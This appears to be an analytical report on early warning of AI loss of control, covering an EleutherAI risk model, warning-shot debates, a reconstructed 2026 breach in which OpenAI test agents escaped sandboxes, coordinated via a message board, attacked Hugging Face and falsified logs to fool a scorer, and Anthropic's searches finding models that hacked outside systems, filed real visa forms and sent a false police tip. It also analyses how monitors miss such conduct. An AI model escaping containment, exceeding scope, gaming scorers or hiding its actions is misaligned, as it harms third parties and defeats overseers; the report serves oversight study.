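In EleutherAI's central estimate, 5% of the work is uncooperative today and developers can see half of it. About 1.4 years after "parity", when AI contributes as much as people do to building AI, the uncooperative share passes 10%, which the group treats as the start of high risk. The share eventually settles at about 25%. There is no single moment at which people hand over control. Among simulated futures that end with a share above 20%, half cross that level within about 1.4 years of parity and the fastest quarter within about five months.

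So control could decline smoothly and still be lost within months. The decline is smooth partly by assumption, because the model holds its main rates constant. EleutherAI notes that if systems suddenly became much more likely to turn out uncooperative, the failure would be abrupt.

The model also gives an estimate of how well visible misbehaviour would work as a warning. In 35% of the simulated futures, the uncooperative share stays below 10% in the long run. That chance rises to 60% if observed misbehaviour at parity is no higher than today, and falls to 29% if it is higher. If a rise above today's level counts as a warning, these figures imply that the warning would occur in nearly 90% of the bad futures but also in about two-thirds of the good ones. Its noise-to-signal ratio is about 0.76, which makes it only a little better than useless. Waiting until AI contributes five times as much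 as people improves the ratio to about 0.5, but by then roughly another year has passed and the fastest failures are well under way.

A low level of observed misbehaviour does not guarantee a good future either. For every good future in the sample, there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good one's.

In this model, sudden failures are easier to see than gradual ones. Newly uncooperative systems need time to learn to hide their misbehaviour, so observed misbehaviour jumps before it falls. Even monitors that caught only 10% of misbehaviour would detect a large relative increase. This assumes that systems learn evasion only after deployment; a system that had learned it in training could hide its misbehaviour from the start.

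All of these figures are based on little evidence. EleutherAI's model assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of it spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. The model also assumes that nobody changes policy in response to what they see. Its forecasts are therefore weak, but it shows that control could be lost even when the trend is steady and unalarming.

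### Whether there will be a warning shot

A warning shot is a limited AI failure serious enough to change what people believe or do about larger ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise against waiting for one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that people survive and learn from would almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

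People might then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say the danger was misuse and that they must hurry to build AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could say the model had been too stupid to detect the trick and that a smarter one would be safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could make good use of even a clear warning. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every component. AI companies cannot explain a model's misbehaviour this way, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. A shock does not guarantee sensible policy either. COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

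Their first argument is sound for the system it describes. An AI that could win, knew it could win and was able to wait would have no reason to reveal itself early. But the argument doesn't cover that system's predecessors, and others disagree with it for that reason. Companies replace models every few months, so a model with goals of its own might expect retraining to erase them before it was strong enough to succeed, and might act too soon. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes it easier for a model to overestimate its chances. Both points make partial, ambiguous warnings more likely, but they don't show that a warning will come before every disaster.

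The second argument is about people, and the evidence is mixed. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly describe the response to earlier signs as a shrug. A year later OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, partly because of the Hugging Face breach. But a shock can also speed up a race, as it did when the United States poured money into science and rockets after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

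Those who expect ambiguous warnings therefore want governments and companies to decide in advance how they would respond to particular events, before panic or commercial interest shapes the response. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that preparation matters, though they would use it to halt frontier development now. A warning shot tends to help people who already have a plan. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, some US officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and used the attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unconnected with them.

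### The breach as a possible last warning

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach, called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was concerned by the shift from models that cheated alone on single tasks to agents that cooperated on a large scale and worked on ways to falsify records of their actions.

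Cotra expected that within six months, agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gain influence as staff delegated more work. She did not predict a takeover in that time. She thought the breach might be the last clear warning because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. Later agents could hide from people too, and companies could play down what they found.

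The evidence for greater cooperation and concealment is strong, but it compares only two points, and there is no scale for measuring "halfway". The remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. Hiding from an automated scorer for a few days is also easier than keeping an operation secret for months from people who are looking for it. The claim that this could be the last warning is more modest and harder to dismiss. Signs have continued since August, including the September incident in which OpenAI's monitors caught a model on the live internet. This suggests that warnings have not already stopped, though the record includes only failures that somebody noticed.

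Calling each incident a possible last chance can also make later alarms less credible. For example, listeners might think it equally likely that a group's alarms are good, with half of them followed by serious harm, or poor, with only 5% followed by harm. They would give the first alarm a 27.5% chance of being right. After five alarms with no harm, they should give the sixth only about 7%. They would be reasoning correctly from what they had seen, even if some of those alarms had prevented harm. People who raise alarms can limit this loss of credibility by stating beforehand what they expect to happen, by when, and what would show that they were wrong. Cotra's six-month forecast partly does this, since it gives a date, around the end of February 2027, when others can begin to judge it.

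## An incident reconstructed: the warnings before the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

Signs of trouble appeared about nine weeks before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, and OpenAI's staff saw three of them. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and the intruders were AI agents OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the agents' main steps, often to the minute, and describes several staff decisions, so readers can measure how much notice each sign gave. The account comes from the company whose safeguards failed, and outsiders have been able to check only part of it.

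### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. That left isolation as the main safeguard. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. But they could all install software through the same internal package server, and they used it to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

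Two models took part, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. A model could therefore be well past the safe limit in this test even if it was within that limit as a product.

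### Nine weeks of signs

On May 8, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not access. The agent worked on it for a long time and eventually tried to reach the internet through the package server. The attempt failed, and there is no indication that anyone at OpenAI noticed.

Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server turned into a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by pooling what they had learned there. On the same day, other agents used login credentials they had found exposed online to write files to Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach, but the target and the means of entry were similar. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw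 several instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The technical report does not record any decision that followed.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security monitor raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

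Late on July 4, the agents crashed the server by overloading it. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found that agents had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes the agents had used and built a replacement. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem.

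Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them. The breach began at 04:38 UTC on July 11, when agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face machine. Later that day agents began running their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator access across several of the company's computer clusters. They had also copied four private code repositories by the time the intrusion ended on July 13.

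| Sign | Who saw it at the time | What they decided | Notice before July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8: an agent tries to get past network limits | Apparently nobody | Nothing | 64 days |
| About May 26: agents use a message board and reach the internet | An internal team | Nothing on record | 46 days |
| June 27: alert about scanning in the research network | On-call responders | The test need not stop | 14 days |
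| July 5: the outage reveals that agents control the server | Incident responders | Rebuild the server, resume on July 7 | 6 days |
| July 8: agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody | Nothing | 3 days |

Even six days was enough time to act. When OpenAI decided to stop the tests on July 19, responders began doing so about five and a half hours after the alert.

The signs look more reliable the longer an observer allows for harm to follow. With a one-week window, only the two July signs count as hits, and the May and June signs count as false alarms. With a 60-day window, every sign counts as a hit except the May 8 attempt, which came too early. An observer reviewing the May sighting at the end of June would have found no reported harm to another company and might reasonably have concluded that the behaviour was only a nuisance.

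Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from this record either, because it covers a single failure and investigators picked out the signs by working backwards from it. The record doesn't show how many similar alerts OpenAI's responders handled that spring without any harm following. Letting the test continue on June 27 was careless if there were two, and easier to understand if there were 200. Even then the decision is hard to defend, because pausing one test for a few days would have caused little disruption, and even a small chance that the alert pointed to something serious would have justified it.

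### How each warning failed

Two of the signs probably went unseen because nobody was running a suitable monitor. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it used them mainly on the coding agents its staff used and not on research runs, where agents tried to get out on May 8 and succeeded on July 8.

In late May and on June 27, the failure came at the next step, when people who had seen the behaviour let the work continue. June 27 is the clearer case because the responders had correctly understood what the agents were doing, so they would not have learned much more from a better detector. A plausible explanation for letting the work continue is that scanning a network looks like ordinary behaviour in a hacking test, but the technical report gives no reasons for the advice.

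Staff did act on July 5, but too narrowly, treating the event as a server flaw and repairing the server. The research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. It may have learned that such routes were worth looking for, and fixing the server could not undo that. The restarted test also still contained tasks that nobody had ever solved, which gave agents a reason to look for such routes.

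The last kind of failure, in which nobody reads the records together, applies to the whole series. Responders knew about the message board on June 27. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. Axios reports that the company cleared the message board during the July repairs. Both accounts can be true if staff removed it with the rest of the damage and did not tell their leaders what it was. A leader who read all three findings together would have seen that agents had reached the internet, organised themselves and taken over a server in under six weeks.

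### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses an AI model to sort its security alerts, and a correlation between several alerts revealed the attack. By then the agents had been inside for about three days, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure.

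The disclosure omits how urgently the system had ranked those alerts, but one of the repairs suggests that urgency was a weak point. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. According to a second-hand account by knightmare (2026) on a Taiwanese IT forum, *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (roughly, "17,000 actions: why didn't they wake the on-call engineer?"), the company's tools had connected some of the signals, but these never reached on-call staff. If this account is right, Hugging Face had the same trouble as OpenAI in getting evidence to someone who could act on it.

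OpenAI's own alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 also fell on weekends. Three dates are weak evidence of a pattern, but agents work through weekends, so a company that runs them needs weekend staff with the authority to stop them.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16 without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. The alert of July 19 was about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, not the Hugging Face breach. While investigating it on July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, so for four days after the disclosure, each company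 had held part of the evidence that would identify the intruders.

In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That description is generous, because the alert came eight days after the breach began and six days after it ended, and staff did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until the next day.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the intruders' commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. A company that waits until an attack to find a usable model takes longer to respond.

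### Signs that emerged only afterwards

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. It found that out-of-bounds probing, in which agents explore and exploit systems outside their task, had increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model, as had cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in later steps.

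Over the same training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, while the rate of its more serious forms, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. Staff watching only the overall rate would have seen nothing unusual, but an indicator that gave more weight to serious cases would have risen before the breach.

The most useful of these later findings concerns the tasks themselves. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. This allows a comparison between the two groups:

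(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI could have used this without reading any agent's reasoning, because a company can list its unsolved tasks from past results. It could then remove those tasks or more closely watch the agents that receive them. Agents also joined the message board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer, another setting that staff choose before a test begins.

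These findings come from one test and might not hold elsewhere. Agents can also cheat on solvable tasks. Still, the unsolved tasks are a leading indicator, because they existed before any agent misbehaved, and acting on them would have taken little effort.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, called the breach a possible last warning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

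More than 50 agents joined the group within a few hours of the first message. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. A few agents with a bad idea could become hundreds in less than three days, which leaves little time for a monitor that responds only once misbehaviour is common.

OpenAI first described the agents as trying to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they seemed more interested in learning how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test accepted as proof of success. But they expected the scorer to also check whether they had found each answer in the permitted way, and they sought records at Hugging Face that might help them fool it. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have cheated without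 attacking anyone.

The agents spent part of their effort falsifying records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents studied showed an interest in doing this, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified activity, all of it in small and obvious tests. This matters for every warning signal that depends on logs. OpenAI says that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, but the investigators found altered results in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both can be true only if the monitors use other records or the two groups counted different things as manipulation.

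The investigators had unusually good but limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chains of thought. They had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves, could not run the research model, and could publish only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but the investigators reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

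The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and might have misled the investigators in ways the investigators didn't notice. The counts of agents and messages are probably accurate to within a modest margin, but descriptions of what particular agents intended are less certain.

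The agreed scope of the independent work excluded the events of May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's internal investigation. That work therefore confirms much of what the agents did but very little about what staff saw and decided. The public has only OpenAI's account of the sightings in May and June, which matter most to the question of early warning. The company had little reason to invent evidence against itself, but it could have left some out.

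### A security failure or a loss of control

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue" or the event a loss of human control. According to Common Dreams, she argued that such terms mistake a faulty reward function for autonomy, when the system was doing a task it had been directed to do and given the access to do. She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes. Security engineer Marius Horatau similarly argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that OpenAI put models trained to exploit vulnerabilities into an environment with an obvious weakness, a shared component with network access, though engineers have known for decades to assume that a sandbox will eventually fail.

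The independent investigation found that the agents' instructions clearly limited them to one specified vulnerability and stated that they would fail if they used another route. Many of them recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but went ahead because they thought it would help the group. The attack was therefore not simply the task OpenAI had set. Other agents had also begun to hand out assignments, so some were following instructions no person had given.

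Khlaaf is right that a badly designed reward and a weak sandbox explain most of what happened, without any hidden ambition on the models' part. Her description fits the agents' disregard of their instructions less well. Whether "loss of control" is the right term depends on its definition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use it only when operators are unable to prevent, constrain or reverse the results. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for days because it did not know what they were doing, but it could stop them once it found out. By that definition, this was a serious failure of oversight but not a loss of control.

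Whether a company sees an incident like this as a security failure or as a case of misaligned models affects which signals it watches. The first view leads it to look at network logs, exposed credentials and unpatched software, and the second to read chains of thought and track how training changes behaviour. Both kinds of evidence were available before July 11, but the alerts that reached staff all came from ordinary security and reliability monitoring.

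### Whether today's monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing. The company says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

There are good reasons to believe this. The agents were very open in their reasoning about what they were trying to do, and Wijk and colleagues found that even those interested in falsifying their actions showed little interest in disguising their thoughts. There were also many chances to catch them. Suppose a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging any one agent. With 50 agents on the board, and if its misses were independent, the chance of flagging at least one would be

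1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The monitor's misses would not be fully independent, because the agents were mostly copies of one model and reasoned in similar ways. But the agents regained internet access about 76 hours before the breach, so the monitor would have had days to succeed. The figure of "more than a day" is either cautious or a sign that the monitor would have missed some of the first steps.

Hindsight still makes the claim look stronger than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that its reviews became better at finding this kind of behaviour because investigators already knew what had happened. A monitor improved by studying one incident should do well on that incident, but it may do worse on the next, which could involve different tools, less explicit reasoning or a model that has learned to hide its aims. The investigators did not test the claim, because OpenAI's remedies were outside their scope.

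OpenAI has also given no false-alarm rate alongside its claim, and a hit is incomplete evidence without one. Cheating is common in tests of this kind. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that all five leading models examined by the UK AI Security Institute tried to cheat in its hacking tests, at rates between 8% and 14%. At those rates, 10,000 agents would make between 800 and 1,400 attempts. A system that paged someone for each attempt would be unusable within a day, so it has to pick out the few that matter. The first notes on the message board are easy to rank as severe now that the breach has happened, but on July 8 they might have looked like one more attempt to cheat.

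A fairer test would run the monitor for several months across all of OpenAI's training and testing, with its settings fixed in advance. The company could then report how many pages the monitor produced, how many of them were serious, and how many planted escape attempts the monitor missed.

A more basic problem with the claim is that OpenAI's staff already had more than the day's notice it describes. They saw signs 46, 14 and 6 days ahead. A page on July 9 or 10 would have helped only if the person who answered it had decided differently from the staff on call on June 27.

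### New rules for stopping and restarting

Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. The rules allow 30 minutes for alerting and 30 minutes for checking, so staff should pause the activity within an hour unless they can show conclusively that the alert is a false positive.

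The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27 the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule it should have stopped, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But if staff can call real behaviour a false positive because it seems harmless, the responders could have given the same advice without breaking the rule.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. By then the agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gained control of one of the machines running their environment. They stole the credentials they used for this at 14:43, so a pause within the hour that the new rules allow would have prevented the theft. One agent solved its assigned task by legitimate means at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

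When it published the technical report, OpenAI was also still building tools to stop tests quickly. One would halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task, and another would end a test if nobody answered a page. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At that speed, nearly all of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding to give the order.

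Another protocol sets out which behaviours staff must report upwards, who must be involved and who decides. Its triggers include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. If a monitor had been watching, the failed attempt of May 8 would have met the first trigger and the notes of the following week would have met the second. The protocol also gives named people the authority to approve a restart.

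That last provision may matter more than the speed of a halt. When the rebuilt package server came online early on July 6, the hacking tests were still stopped, and OpenAI had proof that its agents had taken over the old server. It restarted the tests the next day without having explained why the agents had done that. Restarted work now runs with tighter network limits, instructions and monitoring. But OpenAI has not described any evidence that staff must have before approving a restart, such as an account of why the agents misbehaved or a trial in which they no longer do. Without such a requirement, a team under pressure to resume could again fix the security hole it has found and restart the same agents, which could then look for another.

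## Searches of past records: incidents found months later

The Hugging Face breach also led Anthropic to search the stored transcripts of its own hacking tests for similar events it might have missed. The search began on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. A transcript records a run, including the model's instructions, chain of thought, actions and their results. In such a search, a company picks out the runs in which a failure could have happened, has AI models read them, and gives staff whatever the models flag. This lets the company check old runs for problems that nobody thought to look for at the time.

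### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Within a day, Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. The instructions for these tests stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open.

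Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

The earliest of these events dated from April. Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without finding it because nobody had looked, and the search took only one day. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

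The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a batch of tests that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the batch in August while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR.

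SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this model reached the internet by the same route as a model in an incident Anthropic had already disclosed. If someone had read the January transcript that month, Anthropic could have closed the route before a second model used it.

### One incident in millions of transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

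share passed by the first filter = 9.2 million ÷ 481 million ≈ 1.9%

incidents among flagged transcripts = 4 ÷ 9.2 million = 1 in 2.3 million

If the second-stage reviewer caught every real incident and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 harmless transcripts, it would raise about 9,200 false alarms and four correct ones. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 2.3 million harmless transcripts.

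Many false alarms are acceptable in a search of old records, because staff can recheck them over several weeks and see each run from beginning to end. A live monitor has to raise alarms while the run is still going. If we assume, for illustration, that the 481 million transcripts came from one year, the same two stages would raise about 25 false alarms a day and one real alarm every three months. The person on call would see about 2,300 false alarms for each real one, and might well dismiss the real one by mistake.

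Live monitors therefore work better if they look for a simpler sign that appears before a severe incident. In a test that is supposed to have no internet access, any contact with the internet is a fault, whatever the model does next. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and published its package at around the 1,400th. Each of the runs took at least 10 hours of active work. If the actions were evenly spaced, a monitor that detected the connection would have had about seven hours to stop the run before it published the package.

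Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm mostly means an interrupted test, which is easier to tolerate than an unnecessary emergency investigation. Anthropic later found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. However, it built the monitor after learning what had happened, and the same caveat applies to OpenAI's similar claim.

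Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling often misses rare events. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six affected runs, and a 1% sample about a 6% chance.

Knowing where to look helps much more. In the narrower July search, one run in about 23,500 was affected, compared with one transcript in about 69 million in the wider search. But it was the narrower search that missed the January incident.

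### What the filter left out

The search found no other severe cases, but it could find only those that the first filter could detect. If an agent had sabotaged code or falsified a result without using the internet, its transcript might have contained no public address and never reached the second stage.

The second stage could also have missed cases, because a model's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested separate monitors that read chains of thought after a run, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated. The wider search did find that incident, but Anthropic already knew about it by then.

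Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence of a high hit rate. A search that caught half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner and left open to the internet by mistake. Other kinds of incidents might be harder to find.

PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it first looked for cases as severe as those it had reported in the summer, then broadened the search to milder ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes the milder cases. Models had worked around restrictions on data, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government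 agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form applied for US visas instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practice copy would not load, so the model went to the State Department's website and submitted the real form. It did this 20 times in May and August. All the applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

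The sources disagree about the year of the applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) puts one in May 2026 and the other 19 in August 2026, while PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025. Hoefer places the May application before the August ones, which fits 2026 better. If so, the May application was a harmless early sign of a fault that led to 19 more. The August applications also came after Anthropic had started searching its old records for past incidents, so its tests were still producing new ones during the search.

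### How long discovery took

The next table gives the delay for each case with a known date. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) dates the research model's incident to June. The discovery date for the visa forms comes from a White House statement about incidents on government and other systems. Ghaffary quotes the statement in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives the dates for that case.

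| Case | Event | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the three incidents found in July | April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | About 3 months |
| Research model enters an outside system | June 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 3 to 8 weeks |
| First visa application | May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
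| Other 19 visa applications | August 2026 (disputed) | Late September 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | 72 days |

The later events have shorter delays because each search found older and newer events at about the same time. This pattern does not show that Anthropic was getting faster at detection. The discovery dates mostly reflect when Anthropic decided to search and how widely it searched.

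After an incident was found, the people affected still had to wait to hear about it. Anthropic told the organisations it could reach about the July incidents within three days of finding them, but took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, which the police's spam filter had already caught.

### A diagnosis withdrawn

In July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' conduct. In their chains of thought, the models regularly described the internet as part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed. In September it withdrew that reading. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

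The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during its run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% that way. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so once it had committed to a plan.

Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Telling the model explicitly that a host was on the public internet did stop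 it from publishing by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish.

In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. That decision also looks less reassuring now, because the model continued the attack in most replays. The fourth incident doesn't fit the original explanation. According to SecurityWeek, the model never described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning. It mostly treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise.

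The revised diagnosis is better supported but not final. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. The model's answers to questions about its beliefs changed with the wording of the questions, and AI graders classified much of the evidence. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed as intended. METR has begun an independent investigation.

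A wrong diagnosis weakens a warning because it directs the repair to the wrong place, or to only one of the places that need it. The expected damage depends on two separate rates:

harmful runs = runs × share in which containment fails × share in which the model then does harm

Fixing the test setup lowers the first rate but not the second, which is the share of containment failures that lead to harmful runs. In a simulated recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the second rate was about 80% for Mythos 5 and about 30% for each of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The recreation may not predict behaviour on the real internet, but even the lower rate is substantial.

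The July diagnosis could also have misled other companies, which Anthropic had encouraged to carry out similar reviews. A company that accepted it might have checked its network settings without changing how it trained its models. *Why did my model do that?*, a study of methods for identifying a model's motives, points out that investigators need evidence strong enough to justify serious action or to conclude that an alarm was false. A mistaken innocent explanation can lead people to dismiss a true alarm.

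### Records that nobody made or read

A search of past records cannot recover alerts that a company never recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The internal setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flagged messages, so reviewers received no alerts.

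The conversations themselves survived, so Anthropic could scan them later with another Claude model. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors testing the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the 378 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the 62, but a clean sample of 30 is statistically compatible with as many as about 35 concerning cases among the 378.

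Anthropic had published a risk assessment in February 2026, while the gap was still open, without considering these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised the rating in that assessment from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought, which is a sensible inference after finding one that had lasted 11 months.

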